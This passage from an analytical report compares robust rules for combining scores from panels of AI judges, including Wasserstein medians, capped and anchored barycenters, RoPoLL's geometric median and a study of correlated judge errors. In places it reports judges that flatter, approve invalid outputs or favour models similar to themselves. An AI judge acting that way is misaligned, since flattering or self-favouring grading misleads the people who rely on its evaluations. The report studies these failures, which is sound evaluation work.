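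One of their experiments resembles the problem of combining judges. It simulates the scores, from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives to members of different population subgroups, with one distribution per subgroup. In ten sound distributions, some scores cluster near 0.1 and others near 0.8. In four biased ones, the high scores have dropped to around 0.2. The aim is to recover a typical sound distribution without knowing which subgroups are biased.

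They chose the cutoff by cross-validation, fitting the centre on part of the data and measuring its distance to the rest. To protect this choice from biased distributions, the rule was meant to keep only the nearest 85% of the held-out distributions, rounded up. But the 14 distributions were split into four groups of three or four, so rounding up kept them all. The selected cutoff was 0.06. The next table shows the average W2 distance to the nearest 85% of a separate test set that also contained biased distributions.

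| Estimate | Cross-validation distance | Test distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain barycenter | 0.1551 | 0.1381 |
| Huber–Wasserstein barycenter | 0.1339 | 0.1097 |
| W1 median | 0.1359 | 0.1099 |

Both robust estimates reduced the test distance by about a fifth. They differed by less than 0.2% on a single simulated data set, which is too little to favour either. Both also reduced the test distance, though by less than 2%, in a test on passenger numbers at London Underground stations. The training data mixed 12 stations that are busiest in the morning with five that are busiest in the evening, and the target was the typical morning station. The test distances were 0.0526 for the plain barycenter, 0.0518 for the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter and 0.0522 for the median.

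### Ignoring distance beyond a cap

The Huber loss keeps growing with distance, so a distant piece of probability always has some pull. *Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) removes that pull by capping the distance. In the squared version of the method, the transport cost of moving probability a distance d is min(d, T)², where T is the cap, and the barycenter minimises the weighted sum of these costs. Once a piece of probability is farther away than T, moving it farther doesn't increase the transport cost, so it no longer affects the position of the centre.

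Cheng and Liu prove that such a barycenter exists on a bounded scale and is consistent, but it may not be unique. The cap must also be large enough relative to the honest judges' disagreement. In the earlier panel, five honest judges score between 2.8 and 3.2 and four corrupted judges score 9. With a cap of 0.5, the best centre is 3.0. With a cap of 0.25, the sum of capped squared distances is 0.35 at 3.0 and 0.31 at 9, so the method returns 9 even though most of the judges are honest. The Huber–Wasserstein barycenter cannot fail in this way at any cutoff.

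In their main simulation, Cheng and Liu combined 100 normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The sound ones had means spread evenly between −20 and 20, and the contaminated ones had means between 30 and 70. As the contaminated share rose from 0% to 25%, the capped barycenter stayed closest to the target, followed by the W2 median and then the plain barycenter. The capped barycenter's average distance from the target was 6.59 with the best cap, 30, and 10.82 with a cap of 10, because 10 is small compared with the spread of the sound means.

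The ranking may be due more to the numerical method than to the estimators. All the distributions have the same shape, so we can work out the errors that exact calculations would give in a large sample. The plain barycenter would be off by 50ε, which averages 6.25 over the tested range, and the W2 median by 20ε/(1 − ε), which averages about 3.0. Both averages are lower than the best result for the capped barycenter. The simulation restricted every estimate to 100 fixed points on the scale and used an approximate algorithm, which could explain the discrepancy. Cheng and Liu also picked the cap by comparing results with the known target, which a developer could not do.

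The capped distance has a clearer advantage when most reports contain some bad probability. Cheng and Liu combined the distributions of daily returns of many stocks, using data that included a few implausibly large returns. They measured how far each result was from the plain barycenter of the cleaned data. The distance was 0.869 for the plain barycenter of the full data, 0.868 for the W2 median, and 0.064 for the capped barycenter with a cap of 0.28. A median over whole reports cannot help much here because it needs most of the reports to be clean.

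### Medians with an anchor

All the guarantees so far fail once the corrupted judges have a majority. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues study medians that remain bounded even then. They add a penalty for moving away from an anchor, which the user fixes in advance. For points, the anchored median minimises

‖y − x₀‖²/L + λ₁‖y − x₁‖ + … + λₖ‖y − xₖ‖,

where x₀ is the anchor and L determines how far the reports can move the result from it. For distributions, the anchor is a distribution P₀. One version minimises W2(P, P₀)²/L plus the weighted sum of W1 distances to the reports, and another uses a linearised form of W2 for the reports.

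If corrupted judges with total weight ε change their reports, the anchored median for points moves by at most Lε. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues call this Lipschitz resilience, a concept that Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Villemaud introduced in 2024. The bound again follows from a balance of forces, in which each report pulls with a force equal to its weight. Changing the corrupted reports can therefore alter the total pull by at most 2ε. The anchor's pull grows by 2/L for each unit of distance, so a move of Lε is enough to restore the balance. This argument also holds when ε is one half or more.

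The version with linearised W2 has the same guarantee. For the W1 version, Bonnet-Weill and colleagues prove only that the movement is at most a constant times ε to the power 1/5. This is much weaker, since with two corrupted judges out of nine, the bound is 74% of its value for a fully corrupted panel. For scores on one scale, linearised W2 equals ordinary W2, so developers can use the stronger guarantee.

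The drawback of the anchored median is that it always stays within L/2 of the anchor, whatever the judges report. Suppose nine reward models all give an answer a score of 100, the anchor is at 0 and L is 10. The anchored median is then 5. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues describe this as a loss of exactness, because even when all the judges agree, the result matches their shared report only if that report lies within L/2 of the anchor. The rule also loses equivariance, since adding 100 to every score does not add 100 to the result. The proof that no equivariant rule can survive the corruption of half the panel therefore does not apply to it.

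On a bounded scale, the anchor's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits, because even the plain barycenter moves by at most ε times the length of the scale. For grades from 1 to 5, the anchored median has a stronger guarantee only if L is below 4. With an anchor at 3, it could then never return a 1 or a 5. Anchors are more useful for reward models with unbounded scores, provided the developer knows roughly what a normal score is. The content-recommendation platform Tournesol already uses Lipschitz-resilient rules.

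### The methods on the same panels

The next table compares the methods on panels of nine judges from the earlier worked example, with scores from 0 to 10. Each judge puts all its probability on one score, so the W1 and W2 medians are the same. Trimming removes two judges, the Huber cutoff and the distance cap are both 0.5, and the anchored median has its anchor at 5 and L = 10. The true score is 3.0 in every panel.

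| Method | Two corrupted at 9 | Two corrupted at 3.3 | Four corrupted at 9 | Seven biased by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barycenter | 4.34 | 3.08 | 5.67 | 3.79 |
| Trimmed barycenter | 3.01 | 3.14 | 4.71 | 4.01 |
| Median | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Huber–Wasserstein | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.43 | 3.87 |
| Capped distance | 3.01 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 4.01 |
| Anchored median | 3.20 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 4.00 |

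The capped distance handles corruption best here, but only because the cap suits this panel. The median has no parameter to set and is never more than 0.2 off when the corrupted judges are a minority and the honest ones are unbiased. None of the methods corrects a bias that seven judges share. The Huber–Wasserstein barycenter does slightly better there than the other robust methods because the two accurate judges still influence it, and the plain barycenter does better still because it doesn't limit their influence.

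A median can still move a long way when honest judges disagree. Suppose four honest judges give an answer a 2 and three give it a 4. If two corrupted judges both give it a 2, the median is 2, and if they both give it a 4, the median is 4. The trimmed barycenter moves less, from 2.29 to 3.43. An anchored median with its anchor at 3 and L = 4 moves from 2.33 to 3.22, a change of 0.89, which is the maximum that Lipschitz resilience allows for two judges out of nine.

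Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out another weakness of geometric medians in several dimensions. A participant can sometimes move the median much closer to their preferred outcome by misreporting that preference. In some configurations, a single false report can reduce the distance between the two by any chosen factor. They note that linearised W2 medians have the same problem, so a judge that reports a full distribution may have more room to manipulate the result than one that reports a single number.

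A badly chosen setting does more harm to some methods than to others. A Huber cutoff that is too large lets a minority shift the result further, though only by a bounded amount, while one that is too small gives a result close to the median. A trimming level below the corrupted fraction leaves the error unbounded, and a cap that is too small can let a minority determine the result. The anchored median needs an anchor and a value of L, and a poor anchor biases every result.

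For scores on one scale, all these methods except the capped distance lead to convex problems or sorting. The W1 median only requires sorting the judges' values at each quantile level, and the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter requires a one-dimensional search at each level. The W2 median requires repeated reweighting, but each step only averages quantile functions.

Joint distributions over several attributes are harder to average. Finding the W1 median or the Huber–Wasserstein barycenter is still a convex problem, but finding the W2 median is not. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues approximate the W2 median by computing an anchored median, using the result as the next anchor, and repeating. If the reports have densities and finite moments of some order above 2, every limit of this process either equals one of the reports or satisfies a balance condition that a true median would also satisfy, but it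 may not be the best solution. Cheng and Liu's algorithm alternates between moving the points that carry probability and recalculating how much each carries. Neither step increases the objective. They also show that some optimal solution needs few points. For nine judges who each use five grades, 37 points are enough.

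## RoPoLL, a robust panel of language-model judges

RoPoLL, from three researchers at Amazon Web Services, is the closest test of these methods on real AI judges. It applies the geometric median to panels of three judges. Each judge gives a response a single score on each of several attributes, such as 3 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, rather than a judgment distribution. The earlier methods still apply because a vector of scores is a distribution with all its probability at one point, and W2 between two such distributions is the ordinary distance between the points.

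### Panels that average or vote

RoPoLL builds on PoLL, a panel that Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) to replace a single large judge. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three small models from different companies. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.763, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 alone reached 0.627, or 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run. Each model in the panel tended to overrate its own answers, and using a panel reduced this favouritism.

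Acharya and colleagues describe PoLL as averaging its judges' scores, but it averaged only grades from 1 to 5, where three judges often have no majority. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it took a majority vote. With three judges, the majority verdict is also the median, so PoLL's voting could already withstand one corrupted judge.

Averaging remains a common default. Two software tools for panels, Microsoft's *Grader* and TruLens' *LLM Jury*, average scores unless the user chooses another rule, and both offer the median as protection against one erratic judge. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, instead uses the median of three judges. On its two rubric dimensions that depend most on professional judgment, switching to the average would move more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

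When a minority of judges are unreliable, the median score is only guaranteed to lie within the range of the reliable scores, as with the Wasserstein median. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses the median of five judges and argues that, if two are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. But if the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and both unreliable ones are 1, the median of all five is 0.6, while the reliable median is 0.2.

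### The failures in the model

Acharya and colleagues model several ways in which a judge can fail:

- **Parser fallback.** The judge refuses or produces malformed output, and the parser records a zero for every attribute.
- **Flattery.** The judge gives nearly everything top marks.
- **Inversion.** The judge's scores mirror the truth, so on a scale from 0 to 4 a response that deserves a 3 gets a 1.
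- **Confusion across attributes.** Each score is possible on its own, but the combination is far from the truth.
- **Out-of-range scores.** The parser extracts a number that the rubric doesn't allow, perhaps a very large one.

The benchmark tests cover every failure on this list except flattery, which appears only in a two-dimensional simulation. A judge that inverts scores resembles a flattering judge only on bad responses, which both score highly.

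### The geometric median of score vectors

Suppose three judges score a response for helpfulness and correctness. One reports (3, 2), another reports (2, 3), and the third fails and gets (0, 0). The two sound reports average (2.5, 2.5).

| Rule | Combined scores | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.18 |
| Median of each attribute | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.21) | 0.41 |
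| Trimmed barycenter, one judge discarded | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 |

RoPoLL finds the geometric median with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which dates from 1937. The algorithm starts at the average of the reports, weights each report by the inverse of its distance from the current position, and moves to the weighted average. It repeats the last two steps until the position stops changing. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the position coincides with a report. In the example, both coordinates go from 1.67 to 1.94, 2.09, 2.17 and 2.20, and settle at 2.21. By then the failed judge has 12% of the weight instead of a third. The computation takes microseconds, while each judge takes seconds to produce its scores.

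For three judges, we can calculate the protection exactly. Let δ be the distance between the two sound reports. If the geometric median doesn't coincide with a report, the directions from it to the three reports are 120 degrees apart, because three vectors of equal length cancel only at that angle. The geometric median is therefore never more than 0.29δ from the line segment between the sound reports, wherever the third report is. Taking the median of each attribute separately can give a point up to 0.5δ from the segment. The example reaches both limits.

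Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median partly because it considers all attributes together. Their example is a true score of (2.5, 2.5) on a scale from 0 to 5 and a corrupted report of (0, 5), which looks unremarkable on each attribute but is 3.54 from the true score. This example does not distinguish the geometric median from the median taken separately for each attribute. If three sound judges report (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4) alongside the corrupted report, both medians are (2.45, 2.55). The difference between the medians becomes important when corrupted judges are in the majority.

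The RoPoLL paper also argues for the geometric median over trimming because the median requires no estimate of how many judges are corrupted. It tests trimming only in a simulation, not on real judges. In that simulation, the error was larger than with the geometric median when trimming discarded half as many reports as were corrupted.

### An error bound that needs a large panel

The main theorem combines a count of the good reports with Minsker's bound for the geometric median. It keeps the model's assumption that judges who don't fail are right on average, and adds that their errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It also assumes that, given the true scores, the judges are independent. Let ε be the average probability that a judge fails, d the number of attributes, and β a margin for bad luck, with ε + β below one half. With probability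 at least 1 − exp(−kβ²/2), a share of at least 1 − ε − β of the judges report scores within a distance

r = σ(3.6√d + √(8 ln(2(1 − ε)/β)))

of the truth. Minsker's bound then applies, with ε + β in place of ε.

The guarantee is weak for small panels. With three judges, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 31% even if no judge fails, because β must be below one half. The default margin that Acharya and colleagues suggest gives 9%. Guaranteeing 95% requires at least 24 judges when ε is zero and 67 when ε is 0.2.

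The theorem also allows a large error. With five attributes, ε = 0 and β = 0.4, the bound is 15.6σ. Two score vectors on a scale from 0 to 4 can be at most 8.9 apart, so the bound is informative only if σ is below 0.57. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the constants could be tightened, but this would not change the probability.

Acharya and colleagues stated in an early abstract that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the panel grows. In the full paper, they call that claim incorrect because r does not depend on k. They still say there that their upper bound matches their lower bound on this rate, which cannot be right because no part of the upper bound shrinks as k grows.

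The lower bound is useful because it shows that corruption can make two different truths indistinguishable. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution around the truth and each judge fails 20% of the time. An adversary can then choose the failures so that truths 0.64σ apart produce exactly the same distribution of reports. Any rule therefore has an expected error of at least 0.32σ on at least one of the two truths, however many judges there are.

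### Tests on 13 judges

Acharya and colleagues collected scores on three benchmarks from 13 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 supplied 1,000 responses that trained people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. UltraFeedback supplied 1,000 responses that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-4. For HelpSteer 3, judges rated two responses to the same prompt, and the difference between the ratings gave a single preference score from −4 to 4. The full paper describes this set as having 2,017 items, but its data table and the workshop version show that the evaluation used 100.

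The RoPoLL experiments used four panels of three judges, each panel with between 21 billion and 89 billion parameters in total. They replaced each judge's scores on each item with corrupted ones at rates from 0% to 50%. Cross-attribute corruption set each attribute to the top or bottom of the scale at random. Out-of-range corruption added 10 to the true score, plus noise from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The table compares root mean squared errors, so lower figures are better.

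| Corruption | Panel and benchmark | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attribute, 30% | 38 billion parameters, HelpSteer 2 | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Out-of-range, 40% | 89 billion parameters, HelpSteer 2 | about 4,951 | about 9.2 |
| Zeros or inverted, all rates | 89 billion parameters, all benchmarks | within 0.3 of the median | within 0.3 of the average |
| None | all panels and benchmarks | baseline | up to 6.4% higher |

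Under cross-attribute corruption, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the average's, computed from the same judges' scores. It also did better than taking the median of each attribute separately. Without corruption, using the geometric median typically raised the error by 0.9%. In a separate test of panel size, the error fell sharply as the panel grew from one judge to three, but adding a fourth made little difference.

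The main comparison is with Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters. Under the same 30% cross-attribute corruption, its error was 1.55, which is 1.31 times that of the small panel with the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the panel wins because of the robust rule, not because it uses several judges. But the small panel also beat the large model with simple averaging, which gave an error of 1.45. The comparison also assumes that a very large model fails as often as small ones do. Unlike a single judge, the panel has two other reports to fall back on when one fails.

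One control replaced judges' scores with the true scores plus unbiased normal noise (standard deviation 0.8), kept within the scale. All the rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, because the noisy scores were more accurate than the real judges' scores. Averaging was slightly more accurate than the other rules, as theory predicts. For three independent normal errors on one attribute, the median's root mean squared error is 16% higher than the average's. The median's disadvantage was probably smaller with real judges, because much of their error is shared and neither rule reduces shared error.

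Acharya and colleagues conclude from this control that biased failures threaten panels more than imprecision does. The control shows that robust rules have no advantage when noise is unbiased, but it provides little evidence about which kind of error real judges make. Every corrupted score in the tests was artificial, and the researchers call a test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

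### When two of three judges fail

A panel of three can withstand only one corrupted report, so the geometric median has no guarantee on the many test items where two or more judges fail. If each judge fails independently on 30% of items, two or more fail on 21.6% of items. At a failure rate of 50%, two or more fail on half of the items.

On those items, the result depends on whether the corrupted judges agree with each other. The next table shows each rule's root mean squared error, as a share of the distance from the truth to a corrupted report, for a response that deserves the middle score on all five attributes. It assumes that honest judges report these scores exactly and that trimming discards one judge.

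| Rule | One judge fails | Two give the same wrong scores | Two choose top or bottom marks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Median of each attribute | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed barycenter | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

With five attributes there are 32 combinations of top and bottom marks, so two corrupted judges who choose at random rarely agree on all five. When they disagree, their pulls on the geometric median partly cancel, leaving it closer to the honest report than the average is. Taking the median of each attribute separately does worse because the two corrupted judges agree on any given attribute half the time and decide its score whenever they do. The trimmed barycenter averages the two closest reports, so it always includes at least one corrupted report.

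Parser failures are different because every failed judge reports the same zeros. If each of the three judges fails independently with probability p and honest reports are exact, the average's mean squared error is p² + p(1 − p)/3 times the squared distance between the true scores and the zeros. For the geometric median, the factor is 3p² − 2p³, the probability that at least two of the three judges fail. The two errors are equal at p = 1/6, and above that rate averaging has the lower error.

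| Failure rate | Two or more judges fail | Error of average | Error of geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The same calculation applies to inverted scores, since two judges that invert the truth also agree with each other. This may explain why the two rules gave such similar results in these tests. Acharya and colleagues instead say that such corruption leaves the average unchanged when the wrong scores lie at the midpoint of the scale. But zero is the midpoint only on HelpSteer 3, where scores run from −4 to 4.

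Real parser failures are much rarer than 1 in 6 for most judges, so the geometric median would usually have a small advantage. If a panel's ordinary error is 1 point and a response deserves a 3, failures recorded as zeros at the average HelpSteer 2 rate of 0.59% would raise the root mean squared error of the panel's average by about 0.9%. The geometric median would avoid nearly all of that increase, but it also typically raised error by 0.9% on clean data.

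### What a bounded scale leaves

The theorem that averaging has unbounded bias holds only if scores can fall outside the rubric's range. In the proof, a panel of k judges has a bias of B because one judge, which fails with probability πᵢ, has an average corrupted score kB/πᵢ above the truth. For three judges and a failure rate of 0.59%, a bias of 1 point requires corrupted scores that average 508 points too high. On a scale from 0 to 4, the bias is at most 4ε, or 0.024 points at that failure rate.

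Such extreme scores did not occur in the data. The judges' scores on UltraFeedback all lay between 1 and 5. On HelpSteer 2 they ranged from −1 to 4, so no score was more than one point outside the scale.

The ratio of about 540 between the two errors under out-of-range corruption is therefore a poor guide to the practical benefit. Even the smaller error, 9.2, is more than twice the length of the scale. Always answering 2, without using the judges, would be off by at most 2 on any attribute.

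Software can prevent this kind of damage by clipping, which replaces scores above 4 with 4 and scores below 0 with 0. For a response that deserves a 2, clipping would turn about three-quarters of the out-of-range scores in this test into 4s and most of the rest into 0s. If 40% of scores were corrupted this way, the average would be biased by a little under half a point. That is still a serious error, and the median could still help, but the errors would no longer be in the thousands.

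Clipping must come before averaging. If two judges give a 1 and the third gives 5,000, clipping each score first gives an average of 2, while clipping only the average gives 4. Discarding the impossible score is better still and gives an average of 1. Software can also discard parser failures if it records them as missing instead of as zeros, which look like real grades on this scale. Acharya and colleagues dropped natural parser failures when they measured clean performance. Robust rules are most useful for wrong scores that software cannot detect, such as those caused by flattery or confusion between attributes.

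When scores are bounded, the average also becomes more accurate than the median once most judges fail. Suppose a response deserves a 4, and two of three judges report 0 while the third reports 4. The average is 1.33 and the median is 0.

### The lemma for correlated judges

AI judges often fail on the same items, so Acharya and colleagues extend their theorem to correlated judges. They call a judge good on an item if it has not failed and its scores are within r of the truth. If the correlation between any two judges being good is at most ρ, the effective number of judges is at least kₑ = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the earlier error bound holds with probability at least

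1 − 1/(β²kₑ).

Since β must be below one half, β² is below 1/4, and the formula gives a positive number only if kₑ exceeds 4. As the panel grows, kₑ approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so a positive guarantee requires a correlation ρ below 0.25, even if no judge fails. At ρ = 0.2, a positive guarantee requires more than 16 judges.

The correlations measured on HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback were between 0.45 and 0.53. They give kₑ of about 1.5 for three judges and at most 2.2 for a panel of any size, so the lemma gives no guarantee for panels like these. Other measurements suggest a similar limit. Kohli found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were also equivalent to about two when they counted right and wrong answers.

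The workshop version nevertheless describes the probability as non-trivial for its panels. The full paper says that the bound degenerates for those panels but would be informative for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2. For the bound to be informative at that β, kₑ would have to exceed 25, but a correlation of 0.2 limits it to 5.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which covers deviations in both directions, although only a shortage of good judges matters. Replacing it with the one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, improves the guarantee slightly, to β²kₑ/(1 + β²kₑ), which is always positive. At the measured correlations, the guarantee is still at most 36%, even for an infinite panel.

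Correlation between judges matters only because it changes how often too many of them fail on the same item, as with the bound for trimming. If two of three judges are within r of the truth on an item, Minsker's bound puts the geometric median within 1.15r of the truth, even if the judges' errors are correlated.

Acharya and colleagues also use correlation to justify panels of three, but they use correlations between the judges' scores, which average 0.49 on both HelpSteer sets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. The formula for kₑ requires the correlation between the judges' errors. Scores correlate partly because good judges all recognise good responses, so three accurate judges with independent errors could have highly correlated scores and each still add information. The observed levelling-off after three judges is better evidence for choosing three, although the test stopped at four.

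### Honest judges with a bias

The study's measurements contradict the assumption that judges that haven't failed are right on average. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models used only as reference points rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 did. Several smaller open models rated it higher than GPT-4 did, by a similar amount. These are consistent biases in otherwise normal judges, so they do not fit the model of occasional failures.

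Acharya and colleagues suggest that the geometric median is robust to a mixture of generous and strict judges. For a single attribute, averaging often handles such a mixture better. If two judges score 0.6 too high and the third scores 0.6 too low, the average is 0.2 too high and the median is 0.6 too high. Acharya and colleagues mention correcting each judge's bias using items with known scores before applying the geometric median, but leave this to future work.

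The dissenting minority may be the most useful part of the panel, as in the nine-judge example with a shared bias. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that approved almost everything, including invalid outputs. Majority voting helped only marginally. Treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked much better, although this rule gives the most influence to the reports that a robust average would discount.

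## Nine judges that carry about two independent votes

A rule that protects against a corrupted minority helps only on items where the failing judges are a minority. In May 2026, Kohli measured how often they are not, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of the three sets in ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people per item. For MNLI and SNLI, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct, and each sample contained equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

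### From errors to effective votes

For each judge, Kohli wrote down a vector of 1,000 zeros and ones, with a one wherever the judge's label differed from the human majority. The correlation between two of these vectors shows how far two judges are wrong on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for what this correlation does. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

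p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

On MNLI the average error rate was 32.5% and the average correlation 0.391. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on 10.6% of items. The correlation raises this to 19.1%.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. When the errors of every pair among k judges have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting the two variances equal gives n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). This is the formula already used for RoPoLL, and Kohli takes it from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. For the nine judges, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31.

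The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, but the measured correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Kohli therefore also divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which does not need that assumption, and got 2.16 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 votes on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.56.

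These figures count each answer only as right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, if the truth is 3 and two judges report 1 and 5, both are wrong but their average is right. For a barycenter, the relevant correlation is between the judges' signed errors, and it can be lower or higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong results.

### The shortfall against an independent panel

To measure the effect of the correlation, Kohli simulated the same judges voting independently. Kohli divided the items into thirds by how much humans disagreed on them and, within each third, calculated how often each judge gave each label, depending on which label was correct. The simulation then drew each judge's vote separately from those frequencies, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority.

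The simulated panel was right on about 94% of the MNLI items, while the real panel was right on 72.0%. A rough calculation supports the 94% figure. If nine judges were independently wrong 32.5% of the time, at least five would be right on 87% of items. On up to another 6%, four would be right and the five wrong votes would split three to two between the other two labels, so the right label would still have the most votes.

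Differences in difficulty between the thirds explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, so some of the rest may come from items that people find easy and models find hard. The shortfall has the same effect on combining the reports whatever its cause.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

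| Test | Effective judges | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

This comparison favors the best judge, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it. Still, removing any one of six of the nine judges would have raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI, by 1.3 points in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions theorems in which a small group is better than a large one.

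Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of independent votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Reweighting the votes hardly helped either. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, assuming that errors are independent given the true label. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, the best result for any stable method. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI. Weights based on the correlation matrix closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli expects models that estimate the judges' dependence to face the same limit, but did not test them. The study also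 did not test trimming or Wasserstein medians, but with two possible labels the majority vote is the median, so the AlphaNLI and RewardBench results apply directly to the median.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. This comparison favours people for two reasons. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's 100, which makes them independent once the item is fixed. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so it is always counted as right.

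### Whether the human majority is the right truth

ChaosNLI is unusually ambiguous. Choi (2026) notes in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* that only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each of its MNLI and SNLI items. In one item, the first sentence describes boats "guided by their experienced pilots" and the second says there is a lack of experienced pilots for these boats. Of 100 people, 48 chose contradiction, 45 neutral and 7 entailment. A judge that answers "neutral" here makes an error by Kohli's definition.

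Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third, and on 22 no label was chosen by even half the people. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer.

Some human disagreement is carelessness. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such errors from valid differences in reading. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI items and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. On 37.6% of items, the annotators' second judgments of their own explanations showed at least one label to be an error. After those errors were removed, the items still had 1.5 valid labels on average. The average was 1.28 when a label instead counted as valid only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted an explanation for it. Some of the judges' "errors" are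 therefore probably valid minority readings.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, though. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where human votes don't determine the answers. The panel also did poorly when Kohli compared the full distributions of votes. To match the human labels, 19% of the panel's votes would have to change on the least ambiguous third of items and 35% on the most ambiguous third.

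If the truth is itself a distribution, trimming can also remove part of it. Suppose seven judges call the boat item neutral and two call it a contradiction. Trimming those two would erase contradiction, the reading people chose most often.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Error vectors also don't record which wrong answer a judge gave. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

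Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Shared mistakes are the worst kind for a trimmed barycenter, because it keeps the compact group of reports, and wrong reports that coincide form such a group.

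Judges can also be similar to the models they grade. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark written answers without a key. It accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges in that study favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. A panel's shared bias may therefore depend on which models it grades.

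### An e-commerce panel that beat its members

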